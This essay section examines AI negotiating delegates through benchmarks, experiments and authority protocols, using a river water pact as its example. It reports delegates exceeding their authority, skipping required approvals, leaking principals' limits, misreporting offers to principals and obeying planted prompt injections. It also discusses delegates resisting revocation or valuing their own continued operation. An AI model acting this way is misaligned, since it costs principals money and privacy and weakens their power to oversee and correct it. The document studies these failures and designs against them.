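Researchers have tested AI negotiators mostly on refunds, second-hand goods and supply contracts. These are very different from water pacts, but the tests give some idea of how often each failure happens and whether the principal can see it.

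### Seventeen models with a limit to keep

Liu's SovereignNegotiation-Bench is the most direct test of whether delegates keep to their mandates. The delegate may accept some terms alone and must ask before accepting others. The benchmark has 252 situations, such as a hospital bill or a rental deposit, and the other side uses seven tactics in each, which makes 1,764 scenarios. Fixed rules determine the other side's concessions and the principal's answers. In a tenth of the scenarios, no acceptable deal exists and the delegate should walk away.

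Liu counts a negotiation as a "faithful success" if the delegate reaches the right outcome without accepting terms below the principal's limit, skipping a required approval or revealing something confidential. Seventeen open-weight models, which anyone can download, each played 1,435 of the scenarios, and their rates of faithful success ranged from 6 to 75 percent. Of the 13,755 agreements they reached, 48 percent breached at least one duty. A careful rule-based program achieved 92 percent using only the information the models had, so the task was possible, although Liu wrote the program knowing how the scenarios worked.

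Unauthorised deals were a minority of the breaches. On average across the models, the delegate told the other side its principal's limit in about a third of scenarios. It skipped a required approval, either for a deal or for sharing a protected document, in about 12 percent, and accepted terms below the limit in about 5 percent.

In one of these, an internet provider had offered a customer a $140 credit. Her delegate asked for $165 but added that she would file a complaint if they couldn't agree on at least $145. The provider paid exactly $145. This delegate ran on Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the model with the highest rate of faithful success.

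Asking the customer to approve the deal wouldn't have helped her, because Liu's simulated principals approve any offer that meets their limit, and this one did. To measure the effect of such a slip, Liu tested two models, adding a sentence that stated the limit to each delegate's first message. In negotiations that ended in agreement both with and without that sentence, adding it lowered results by about 0.3 on a scale where 0 is the principal's limit and 1 is the best deal a faithful delegate could get. That is close to a worst case, because Liu programmed the other side to exploit any limit it learned, and current language models often fail to do so.

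A river town whose delegate mentioned that it breaks even at 5 would run the same risk, whatever cap it had published.

Delegates also kept using old instructions. When principals tightened their limits partway through the talks, 13 percent of the agreements reached afterwards met the old limit but not the new one. Requiring the principal's approval works well against this mistake, because a council that has just seen a drought forecast, for example, will judge the text by what it wants now.

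Among the tactics that changed only the other side's wording, prompt injection did the most damage. The models followed a planted instruction in 5 to 57 percent of the scenarios that contained one. One delegate handed over its principal's passport number and home address because a message claimed that a compliance check required them. False deadlines and invented company policies, which often work on people, made almost no difference.

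Liu tried remedies on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. Software that blocked binding steps without approval removed nearly all the unauthorised agreements. It didn't prevent disclosures, because it didn't read the delegate's messages, and the rate of faithful success barely changed. A set of instructions from another benchmark reduced breaches, but largely by making the delegate less likely to agree to anything, and the share of scenarios that ended in a deal fell from 59 to 26 percent. Of the three failures, exceeding authority therefore looks the easiest to prevent from outside the model, without the principal having to trust the delegate.

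Approval also depends on what the delegate tells its principal. Some delegates asked their principals to approve an amount that the other side had never offered. One model did this in 27 percent of scenarios, and the others in no more than 7 percent. Some of these requests may have been harmless questions about whether the delegate could propose the amount. Even so, a council would be wise to vote on the exact text its neighbours have accepted rather than on its delegate's summary.

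Better delegates exist than the ones Liu tested. Liu turned off extended reasoning where the models allowed it, set it low for OpenAI's open models, and tested no closed frontier models, which developers offer only as a service. Each model played each scenario once. But the test was too easy in one respect, because the simulated principals answered every question immediately and never approved a deal they should have refused, unlike the programmers in Anthropic's study who approved dangerous commands.

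### Stronger models and determined customers

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested closed models from OpenAI and Google along with Alibaba's Qwen models. The nine models played 9,840 negotiations against one another, in which a buyer and a seller had to agree on an order quantity and a price, and only the buyer knew how strong demand would be. The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations. The middle tier did so in 0.6 percent, and the flagship models never did.

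Accepting a loss is much like accepting terms below a reservation value, so the strongest models seem able to respect that kind of limit, at least when their instructions include the formulas for profit. The experiment doesn't show whether they would stop and ask when they should. Liang and Xu deliberately left out the approval rules and human sign-offs used in commercial systems to see how the models bargain without them.

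Liang and Xu's delegates also faced other models bargaining for profit, which is an easier test than facing people who want to see a delegate fail. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how journalists talked an AI agent running a shop in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal* into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. In an earlier trial at Anthropic, employees goaded a shopkeeper running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic has long since replaced that model, so the episode is weak evidence about current models.

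Both shopkeepers' jobs included setting prices. A rule that lets an agent sell things doesn't stop it from giving them away unless the rule also sets a minimum price. An owner who had to approve each sale would have caught the free PlayStation at once, but might have missed a long series of small discounts, which a patient counterparty would probably seek instead.

### A market where nobody signed off

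In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude buy and sell belongings for them, with $100 each to spend. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they would like it to bargain. The delegates then negotiated with one another on the company's messaging system, and nobody could step in or approve a deal. Apart from the budget, the delegates had a nearly open mandate. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later met to exchange the goods. Anthropic says it wouldn't recommend the arrangement for real use.

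The company also ran the market three more times without exchanging any goods. In two of the four runs, every delegate used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. People completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

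People with the weaker delegate didn't notice. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair, and gave deals by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. They also ranked the results of all four runs side by side before learning how the runs differed. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run. If they had all chosen at random, a split at least that favourable to Opus would have occurred about 17 percent of the time.

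This suggests that ratification may not protect principals from poor bargaining. The bicycle's owner might well have approved a sale at $38, having no way to tell from the offer that $65 was available. A council voting on a river pact would know even less than the employees did. They could compare four versions of the same market, while the council would see only one negotiation. It could check whether the pact met its own limit, but not whether a better delegate would have negotiated better terms.

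The evidence is limited because the participants were volunteers from an AI company, and only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. Many of them may not have cared about a few dollars. Their rankings also covered everything they had bought and sold, so some of the 11 who preferred their Haiku run may have reasonably done so because it got them something they really wanted, even at a slightly worse price.

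Approval would catch more bad bargaining if principals had something to compare the deal with. Someone selling a bicycle can look up what similar ones have sold for, but a pact on a particular river or a limit on a new kind of weapon often has no comparable deal.

### Guessing what people want

Approval is a good check on misjudged preferences when the principal knows what they want and reads what they are approving. In Project Deal, one delegate guessed its principal's taste correctly but bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had, because nobody had told it what he owned. Another delegate, arranging for its principal to spend a free day with a colleague's dog, made up a story about having just moved house. Either principal could have spotted the mistake by glancing at the exchange.

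Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, measured how well delegates understood the people they served. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Each employee and their delegate also ranked the same ten books. The delegates put 61 percent of the pairs of books in the same order as the employees did, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

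Anthropic considers that surprisingly good for such a short chat. It would still be a weak basis for deciding when a town should go without water. The delegates traded well given what they knew, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they served. This suggests that a longer interview could help some principals more than a better negotiator would.

A delegate for a council would have much more information, including budgets, minutes and past votes, but its job would be harder because a council doesn't have a single ranking of preferences to discover. If nine councillors want a summer cut and nine want a winter one, the delegate can't determine which the town wants by listening more carefully.

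People also differ in how well they can instruct a delegate. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write instructions for AI buyers and sellers, and compared the results with those of people who bargained directly. The paper reports that the delegates' results varied more, if anything. The gender and personality of the person writing the instructions helped to predict how well the delegate did, even though the delegate had no access to this information. In some cases the effect was the opposite of the one in human bargaining.

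Imas, Lee and Misra call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency". They also warn of "specification hazard", the danger that arises when a delegate's instructions don't fully capture what their author wants. According to notes on a talk about *Agentic Interactions*, the participants bargained over cars, and the bad prompts set strict boundaries, such as a minimum or maximum price, while the good ones gave a rich set of instructions.

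That is a problem for bounded mandates, which consist largely of strict limits. The council needs the cap of 3 to stay in control, but a delegate that knows only the cap can't tell whether the town would accept a deeper cut in return for a share in a neighbour's reservoir. The council would have to explain its reasons too, which would give the delegate more secrets to keep, and Liu's results show how easily secrets leak.

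### Advisers, coaches and delegates in groups

Most of these experiments involve two sides, though the chip-trading games of Zhu and colleagues had three players. Groups did somewhat better when they had access to a Delegate that acted without giving them a veto, but the players preferred an Advisor whose suggestions they could change. One explained, "I also like that I still have full control." About 21 percent of players wanted no AI next time, slightly more than chose the Delegate.

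In the Delegate games, players chose each turn whether to let the AI act for them. They let it make 49 percent of their proposals but only 26 percent of their decisions about other players' offers, and they used it less for those decisions as the game went on. Accepting or rejecting an offer is easier than inventing one, so people may have needed less help with it. Still, without being told to, many players settled on something like ratification, in which the AI drafts and the person accepts.

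Zhu and colleagues blame the Advisor's poor results on what players did to its suggestions, which they call a "human filter". Players sent 71 percent of the Advisor's proposals unchanged. When they changed one, they made the trade smaller more often than larger. The Coach had even less influence. Players changed their own proposals after its feedback only 31 percent of the time, and when answering an offer they kept their first decision 96 percent of the time.

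But the filter doesn't fully explain the gap between the Advisor and Delegate games. AI-assisted proposals led to 158 trades in the Advisor games, with an average joint gain of 3.20, and 160 in the Delegate games, averaging 3.29. Trades that people proposed without help differed more, averaging 2.68 in the Advisor games and 3.11 in the Delegate games. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Delegate's good offers may have improved everyone else's, but they concede that stronger players may have chosen to play by hand when the alternative was a Delegate. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that a human veto destroys value.

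*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same game, compared 216 people with two older language models and a program written specially for the game. The program did best, and GPT-4o did about as well as the people. But the people mostly proposed swaps of roughly equal numbers of chips and looked for a profit, while the language models offered generous terms that others rarely refused, sometimes as many as five chips for one. Many of the models' proposals lost value. A principal who looked only at the final score would have missed how readily the delegate gave chips away, which could matter a great deal against an opponent who noticed.

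Collective-risk dilemmas resemble a pact more closely than the chip games do. Each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common fund, and if the fund misses its target, everyone risks losing what they kept. The river pact is a strict version, because it fails if even one town stays out. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues as evidence that delegating to agents can increase cooperation in these dilemmas, possibly because people who instruct an agent beforehand decide on the whole game at once and can't pull out halfway through when a neighbour looks unreliable. The study predates today's language-model delegates, and its game leaves out the haggling over what the target should be and who should pay most.

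### Bargaining skill and where it comes from

Current models are very good at reaching deals, but they are slow. The models that Liang and Xu tested agreed in 98.9 percent of negotiations and captured 95.4 percent of the possible gains, before accounting for delay. They took almost three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. Under Liang and Xu's discounting of later rounds, the delay eliminated 21 to 34 percent of the possible gains.

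They treat that figure as a stress test, and the actual loss would usually be tiny for software that can exchange offers in seconds. The loss becomes significant if people have to approve each round. If each approval took two days, the extra 1.7 rounds would add about three and a half days. The flagship models found better contracts than the weakest ones but took more rounds, so a council that insisted on approving every round would lose the most time with the best delegates.

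How buyers and sellers split the gains depended heavily on which company made the models. When models from the same company bargained on both sides, buyers received an average of 40 percent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. Alibaba's flagship was highly capable, but it kept only 27 percent when it sold to other companies' flagships. In Liang and Xu's results, a principal could protect itself by paying for a stronger delegate, as Project Deal might suggest, when choosing within one company's range, but not always when choosing between companies.

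A principal reviewing one contract would be unlikely to detect such a tendency. If a town's delegate habitually makes concessions when selling, the council will probably conclude that its neighbours bargained hard.

The studies seem to disagree about how much instructions matter. In Project Deal, people who asked for aggressive bargaining did no better than the others, once Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices. In Project Swap, the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. But in Liang and Xu's experiment, the two delegates were told how patient to be, and those instructions accounted for 90 percent of the variation the design could explain in how they split the gains.

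These findings are probably compatible. "Negotiate hard" is advice about style, and it gives the other side no new reason to concede. In Liang and Xu's game, both sides knew how patient the other was, and a side that can wait has an advantage over one that can't. A principal can exploit this by giving its delegate more patience than it has itself. A town that will run out of water by August could tell its delegate to bargain as if it had all year, but this works only if the neighbours believe the delegate and don't know about the shortage.

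Friendliness may also work better than toughness. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), a study of the contest's more than 180,000 negotiations, found that warmth was strongly associated with reaching deals and with getting more value from them. Long conversations were associated with impasses, although it's hard to say which caused which, since difficult negotiations take longer.

### From used bicycles to pacts between states

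The 186 deals that Anthropic's employees carried out were worth about $22 on average. Nobody had to keep a promise for years or check whether the other side was keeping its own. A bad deal cost somebody a few dollars, whereas a bad arms-control treaty could leave a country open to attack.

Unanimity would also magnify the delegates' errors. Gemma-4-26B-A4B skipped a required approval in 10 percent of Liu's scenarios. If every delegate had that error rate and erred independently, at least one would overstep in 27 percent of pacts among three towns and 65 percent of pacts among ten. Delegates that run on the same model would tend to make the same mistakes. That would lower those figures, but when an error occurred, several delegates would overstep at once, and all of their towns might have to reopen the deal.

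States would also face far more capable opponents than a scripted refund desk. An intelligence service could spend months finding the wording that makes a rival's delegate reveal its negotiating limit. One success would be enough, and no parliamentary vote could undo the disclosure.

In other ways, a state is better placed than someone selling a bicycle. It can brief its delegate for weeks, whereas Project Swap allowed five minutes, and have lawyers and specialists read the text before anyone signs. Their review should catch most terms that exceed the delegate's authority and many that misjudge what the country wants. Bad bargaining would still be hard to detect, as it is with human diplomats, because ministers ratifying a treaty can't tell what better negotiators would have got.

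Experience will help companies more than states. A company that closes thousands of small supply contracts a year can try two models side by side, as Anthropic did, measure how much the weaker one loses, and replace it. A government that signs a major security treaty once a decade has no such record to learn from, and each treaty differs from the last.

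## Ways to grant authority and keep the power to withdraw it

If a town council's AI delegate signs an agreement with the town's neighbours on Monday to cut water use, the council still owes them that cut even if it dismisses the delegate on Tuesday. The neighbours value the promise because the town can't freely withdraw it, but full control would include the power to do so. A council that wants both reliable agreements and full control therefore seems to want two incompatible things.

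The conflict is narrower than that, because a council can take back either the delegate's mandate or a commitment the delegate has made. Withdrawing the mandate only prevents new commitments, so neighbours who already hold a signed pact lose nothing. Undoing a commitment releases the town from a pact it has already joined, which could seriously harm the neighbours.

In the river pact, each town pays 2 and gains 5 only if all three take part, so whether a town should join depends on how likely the others are to stay. If the other two can leave at any time, and each stays with an independent probability of 0.6, a town that has made its cut expects to lose 0.2, so it shouldn't join. At a probability of 0.95, it expects to gain about 2.5. The pact depends on the towns being unlikely to leave, but not on each council keeping the same delegate.

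A council can therefore keep the power to withdraw a mandate with almost no disadvantage to anyone, except in two cases. A town that hopes to gain from a published cap has to convince its neighbours that it won't raise the cap during the talks. And neighbours who haven't heard about a withdrawal may keep dealing with a delegate that no longer has authority.

### What each design gives up

One common design requires the delegate to seek approval for deals within a set range. The river town's delegate might accept costs of up to 3 on its own, ask the council about anything above that up to the break-even point of 5, and refuse anything higher. The council gives up its say over the lowest-cost deals, and the doubtful ones take longer. A new party to the pact or a clause with no end date could also trigger the need for approval. However, neighbours who know that the delegate can ask for permission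 to go higher have less reason to treat 3 as its final offer.

Councils can also approve a whole plan instead of each step. *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes Plan Mode, a Claude Code feature that Anthropic introduced to reduce approval fatigue. Claude shows the user everything it intends to do, the user edits and approves the plan, and Claude then carries it out, though the user can still interrupt. A council could approve a negotiating plan that listed which concessions its delegate may make, in what order and in return for what. The council would no longer review each concession, but the delegate would still have to return to the council if the neighbours proposed something the plan didn't cover. If the council had to vote in public, its neighbours would also see the plan.

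Budgets and expiry dates limit the damage from a series of deals. With a total budget of 6, a delegate that may accept a cost of 3 per pact would have to stop after two pacts at that cost. An expiry date protects a council that forgets to withdraw an old mandate. Both can also block good deals, because the budget may run out or the mandate may expire just before the best offer arrives. Neighbours who know the expiry date can also hold back until the delegate is short of time.

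Some agreements take effect unless a party vetoes them within a set time, as technical amendments to the 1974 shipping convention do. This helps most when parties are slow to decide rather than opposed. Suppose ten towns must all accept a text, and each council has a 0.98 chance of supporting it and a 0.9 chance of deciding within the window. The pact passes 28 percent of the time if every council must vote yes, and 83 percent of the time if silence counts as consent. In just under 2 percent of cases, the silence rule passes the pact even though at least one council opposed it but didn't act in time.

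The veto window carries that small risk. It also imposes a fixed wait, unless the rules let the pact start as soon as everyone has approved it. Where the law requires a vote in favor, a council can't treat silence as approval unless the legislature changes the law.

Unlike the designs so far, an escape clause with a price works after the town is bound, so it deals directly with the conflict between commitment and control. Suppose the river pact is running and one town's main well fails, raising the cost of its cut from 2 to 9. The town now loses 4 by staying, but if it leaves, the pact collapses and each of its two neighbours loses its net gain of 3. With an exit fee of 6, enough to compensate both neighbours, the town will stay, because losing 4 is better than paying 6. If the cost rises to 12, the town would lose 7 by staying, so it pays the fee and leaves. Both choices are best for the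 three towns together.

With a fee of 1, the town could leave far too easily, while a fee of 100 would keep it in the pact even when staying was ruinous. By setting the fee, the towns choose how much commitment to trade for control. The neighbours accept the risk that they may receive money when they need water. The towns must also agree on the fee in advance, when each has a reason to exaggerate what it would lose.

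Treaties between states seldom charge a party for leaving, but some require notice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The notice period gives the other parties some time to respond but doesn't compensate them.

### Showing others what a delegate may do

Most of these designs work only if the other side can check what a delegate may do and whether its authority is still valid. Existing software standards are poorly suited to this. OAuth 2.0, for example, lets a person allow a calendar service to read their airline bookings. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that the standard assumes a person consents at the time and that authority passes only once, from one program to another. An agent that works overnight and passes parts of its job to other agents fits neither assumption. Developers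 who use the standard unchanged must either let the agent pose as its user or give it a broad, permanent key. Either choice makes it hard to establish later who authorised what.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a "delegation token" to these standards. A user proves their identity to a provider that others trust, registers the agent there, and signs a token that links user and agent. The token can state the agent's task and limits, when its authority expires, and where to check whether the user has revoked it. A river town's token might cover water pacts with its two neighbours at a cost of up to 3, until 30 June. Before accepting the delegate's signature, each neighbour's software would check the token and verify with the provider that it was still valid.

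People would find it tedious to write such limits in a formal language, so South and colleagues would have an AI model translate ordinary instructions into precise rules for the user to correct and approve. The rules would mainly restrict which resources the agent can reach, such as files or accounts, because conventional software can enforce these restrictions even if someone has tricked the model. This works well for withholding a signing key, but much less well for an instruction such as "accept only if the farmers can live with it".

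Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for purchases by AI agents. It separates the user's grant of authority from the agent's commitment to a purchase. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who won't be present for the purchase signs an "open" mandate that sets conditions, such as two concert tickets for no more than $1,000. When the agent finds suitable tickets, it signs a "closed" mandate for that exact purchase. The seller checks the closed mandate against the open one and issues a receipt. The open mandate should expire as soon as the task allows.

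AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes limits on the amount of each payment, the total, the payees, the dates and the number of repeat payments. A seller that is unsure whether a purchase meets the conditions can ask the user to approve it. AP2's designers assume that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, so the protocol treats every AI model as a potential attacker and requires conventional code to do the checking. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry association known for its work on replacing passwords, announced that it would use AP2 and a related framework from Mastercard as a starting point for common standards.

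AP2 covers purchases, which need one buyer and one seller, but developers can add new kinds of limit if they specify how to check them. The river towns could likewise make a delegate's signature count only if the other two towns have signed the same text. That would prevent a delegate from committing its town to a cut while a neighbour stays out.

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that keeps a permanent record of every grant of authority to an agent. A revocation adds an entry without erasing earlier ones. The record therefore proves what the agent was once allowed to do, but anyone about to rely on that authority must check whether it still applies. A recent copy of the agent's status may be enough for a low-risk payment, while a high-risk one can require a live check. The system also sets money aside before it authorises a payment, so that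 two simultaneous payments can't both use the last of a budget.

An agent can act alone within its band of authority. Beyond that, a person has to approve the exact transaction, which the system identifies by a code computed from its details. If anyone changes the amount or the recipient, the code no longer matches and the approval is invalid. The approval covers only that transaction and doesn't widen the agent's mandate. A council could use the same method to make sure its delegate signs the text it voted on. The paper's five authors are all executives of ChainIT, whose products the paper describes, so the paper is better evidence that such a system is conceivable than that it works.

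Revocation is harder when a delegate has passed work to other agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a design that revokes a single link in a chain of delegation. A shared agent stays available as long as another valid chain leads to it. If two towns used the same agent to model the river, one could withdraw the authority it had granted without ending the other's access to the agent.

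### A negotiator that may not commit

*GAIA* (Zhao and Li, 2025) applies several of these ideas to business negotiations. The AI delegate may ask questions, summarise options and draft non-binding proposals, but it needs approval for anything binding. It must also gather information before it bargains. In one example, a delegate recruiting a software developer must learn at least eight of eleven facts, such as the candidate's skills and start date, before it discusses pay.

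The system checks each message for binding language and for terms outside the delegate's limits before sending it. It would change "we commit to" to "we're exploring", for example. The recruiter's delegate may discuss salaries from $80,000 to $100,000, so when the candidate asks for $105,000, the delegate stops and writes to the hiring manager. It explains what it has learned and asks whether to hold at $100,000, seek a bigger budget or continue the search. This takes much less of the manager's time than following the whole conversation.

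*GAIA* is a specification with a test plan, so nobody yet knows how often its check would miss a commitment. Zhao and Li themselves note that software trained to detect commitment phrases can miss paraphrases. A standing notice that nothing binds the company until a named person signs would be a useful second safeguard, since courts would generally respect it.

One suggested reply to a counterparty who asks for $65,000 seems unwise. The delegate says that its approved range is $50,000 to $60,000 and that it can ask for approval to go higher. The counterparty then knows that $60,000 is available and that this limit might move, so the principal has revealed its limit without gaining the advantage of a firm one.

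### Delegates with no lasting goals

Revoking a mandate does little good if the delegate resists. A delegate that has come to care about the river pact for its own sake might hurry to sign before its mandate expires, or play down bad news that could lead the council to withdraw.

Some AI researchers favour "supervised delegation", a middle course between software that people operate step by step and AI systems that pursue their own aims indefinitely. The delegate can plan and make decisions without constant help, but it has no lasting goals outside its task. It won't do something its principal has expressly forbidden, even if it believes it understands the principal's interests better than the principal does. When the task ends or the principal cancels it, the delegate has no further reason to act.

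People would supervise such delegates throughout their use. Users would report when a delegate misunderstood them or acted without instructions, and developers would use those reports to train it further. Developers would also penalise actions that went beyond the task, even helpful ones, so that the delegate learned to stay within it.

This restraint has drawbacks. A delegate that the council has asked to negotiate with two neighbours wouldn't approach a fourth town upstream, even if the council would have welcomed it. It also wouldn't actively prevent the council from making a series of bad decisions.

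Training may also fail to produce the restraint. An AI system that has to stay in operation to finish its tasks might learn to value staying in operation, and it could behave just like a system without that value until someone tried to stop it. Developers can reduce this risk by including tasks where the system should stop or give up an advantage, but they can't anticipate every goal that training might encourage. A long task, such as keeping a pact working for 20 years, is also very close to a lasting goal. A council could instead give its delegate a series of one-year tasks and decide each year whether to renew them.

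### Instructions that leave nobody worse off

Some authority is easier to grant because it can't make the principal's position worse. One example is the authority to make a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how delegates bargain that leaves every principal at least as well off, whatever the outcome would have been without it. Principals can accept such a change without agreeing on what result would be fair or who would have won.

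*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example that is easily adapted to two towns sharing a reservoir. Each town's delegate can insist or yield. If both insist, the talks collapse and each town loses 9. The downstream town could also give up the reservoir, which would be worth 8 to the upstream town and 0 to itself. It would never do this unprompted, because it always gets more by yielding than by giving up the reservoir.

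Before the talks, the councils agree that their delegates will bargain as usual but with new consequences for each combination of moves. Unless both delegates insist, the downstream town gives up the reservoir and the upstream town pays it 3, 4 or 5, depending on how the delegates bargained. If both insist, a lottery gives a 5 in 12 chance that the talks collapse as before and a 7 in 12 chance that the towns share the reservoir as if both had yielded. The table lists the upstream town's result first.

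| What the delegates do | Old result | New result |
|---|---|---|
| Both insist | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 on average |
| Upstream insists, downstream yields | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Upstream yields, downstream insists | 1 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Both yield | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

Each new result is half the old one plus 2.5. This doesn't change the relative appeal of insisting and yielding, so the delegates should bargain as they would have under the old results. No result is worse for either town, and each is better for at least one of them. A fixed compromise of 4 each might have failed, because both councils would have refused it if each expected to win 5.

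The councils still have to commit in advance to the payments and the lottery, and trust that the delegates will bargain the same way. A council might well encourage its delegate to insist more often once a clash means an average loss of 2 instead of 9, even though in theory it has no reason to. In experiments on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing these payments made such improvements considerably more common and larger than earlier methods did.

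Another version gives a delegate a "surrogate goal", a harmless substitute for something its principal cares about. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) imagine that Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob tells his AI agent to be as concerned about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

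Alice will switch to the substitute threat only if she believes the agent treats both threats alike. Oesterheld and colleagues tested ways to make a model do this in 101 scenarios. Instructing a model to adopt the goal worked much less well than further training, or than a three-step procedure that detected the substitute threat, translated it into an ordinary one and had the model answer that. This procedure also had the fewest side effects. The researchers did the further training on GPT-3.5, a very old model, so current models may follow the instruction better.

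A third approach lets delegates bargain as usual. Only if their programs detect that their demands are incompatible do they replace the resulting conflict with an outcome that is better for both. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls this "renegotiation". In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, two parties simulate a war and accept the simulated result instead of fighting.

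The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use such methods by default, but warns that the people overseeing them could rule the methods out by mistake. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, but this would prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it could not reach anyone. The group suggests an exception for such cases. The exception would need careful drafting, because the AI system might be the one judging whether anyone was available.

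Surrogate goals arguably work only if a principal adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment. If a council sets its demands when a clash can no longer hurt it, it can safely demand more, and its neighbours may refuse to take part. A council that expects hard bargaining should therefore consider surrogate goals before it publishes a cap. It can do this at an ordinary meeting before the talks begin, so requiring human approval needn't be an obstacle. It is still unclear when each side would choose to join, especially if one side can commit itself first.

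### When waiting costs more than a mistake

A principal can decide whether to require approval by comparing the loss from waiting with the expected loss from a wrong deal. Suppose waiting causes a loss of 3 and the delegate has a 0.05 probability of making a wrong deal. If a wrong deal causes a loss of 40, the expected loss is 2, so the principal should let the delegate act. If it causes a loss of 400, the expected loss is 20, so the principal should wait. The two options are equal when a wrong deal causes a loss of 60.

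This assumes that approval catches every mistake. If the people approving deals notice only one bad deal in seven, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, approval prevents less than 3 of the expected loss of 20. Approval is then no longer worth the wait, but the delegate shouldn't go ahead either, because most of the expected loss remains. The principal needs a narrower mandate or a better check.

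An escape clause can also make delegating the better choice again. If a principal can leave the bad deal for a fee of 40 after suffering 10 in damage, the total loss is 50 instead of 400, and the expected loss falls to 2.5. This works only if leaving ends the harm.

If the river towns' figures are annual and the pact runs for ten years, each town gains 3 a year and loses 0.25 by waiting a month for the council. If there is a 0.05 probability that the delegate signs a text that raises the cost of the town's cut from 2 to 7 a year, the town risks losing 50 over ten years, an expected loss of 2.5. This is ten times the loss from waiting, so the council should vote on the pact.

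A drought could reverse the result. If the town would lose 3 from a month's delay, signing would be slightly better than waiting. The council would do better still to let the delegate sign a two-month pact, which would be nearly as fast and leave the council with almost all its control. Over two months, the town would lose about 0.8 from the same bad terms, making the expected loss about 0.04, and the council could vote on the ten-year text in the meantime.

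Once the pact is running, the delegates might adjust each town's share every week as the river rises and falls. If waiting causes a loss of 0.02 and a wrong adjustment causes a loss of 0.1, the expected loss from adjusting is 0.005, so the delegate should act alone. But 52 adjustments based on the same faulty forecast could cause a loss of 5.2 in a year. An annual limit of 1 on the total loss from adjustments would force the delegate to return to the council after ten of them.

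For a pact on a dangerous weapon, the rule nearly always favours waiting for approval. If a wrong deal would do a million units of harm and waiting would do 3, the delegate would need an error rate below three in a million to justify acting without approval. The models in Liu's benchmark overstepped far more often than that. Better models would make fewer errors, but nobody has shown a rate close to that. A government facing a possible catastrophe may also want to be more cautious than the average loss alone would justify.

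Principals usually know much more about the harm from delay than about how often their delegate is wrong. A council could have its delegate record what it would sign before each vote, then compare that record with the council's decision. Even 50 votes without a serious disagreement would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 6 percent, and a council that votes once a month would need more than four years to collect them. Weekly adjustments would provide 50 comparisons in about a year, but would be weak evidence of how the delegate would handle a ten-year pact.
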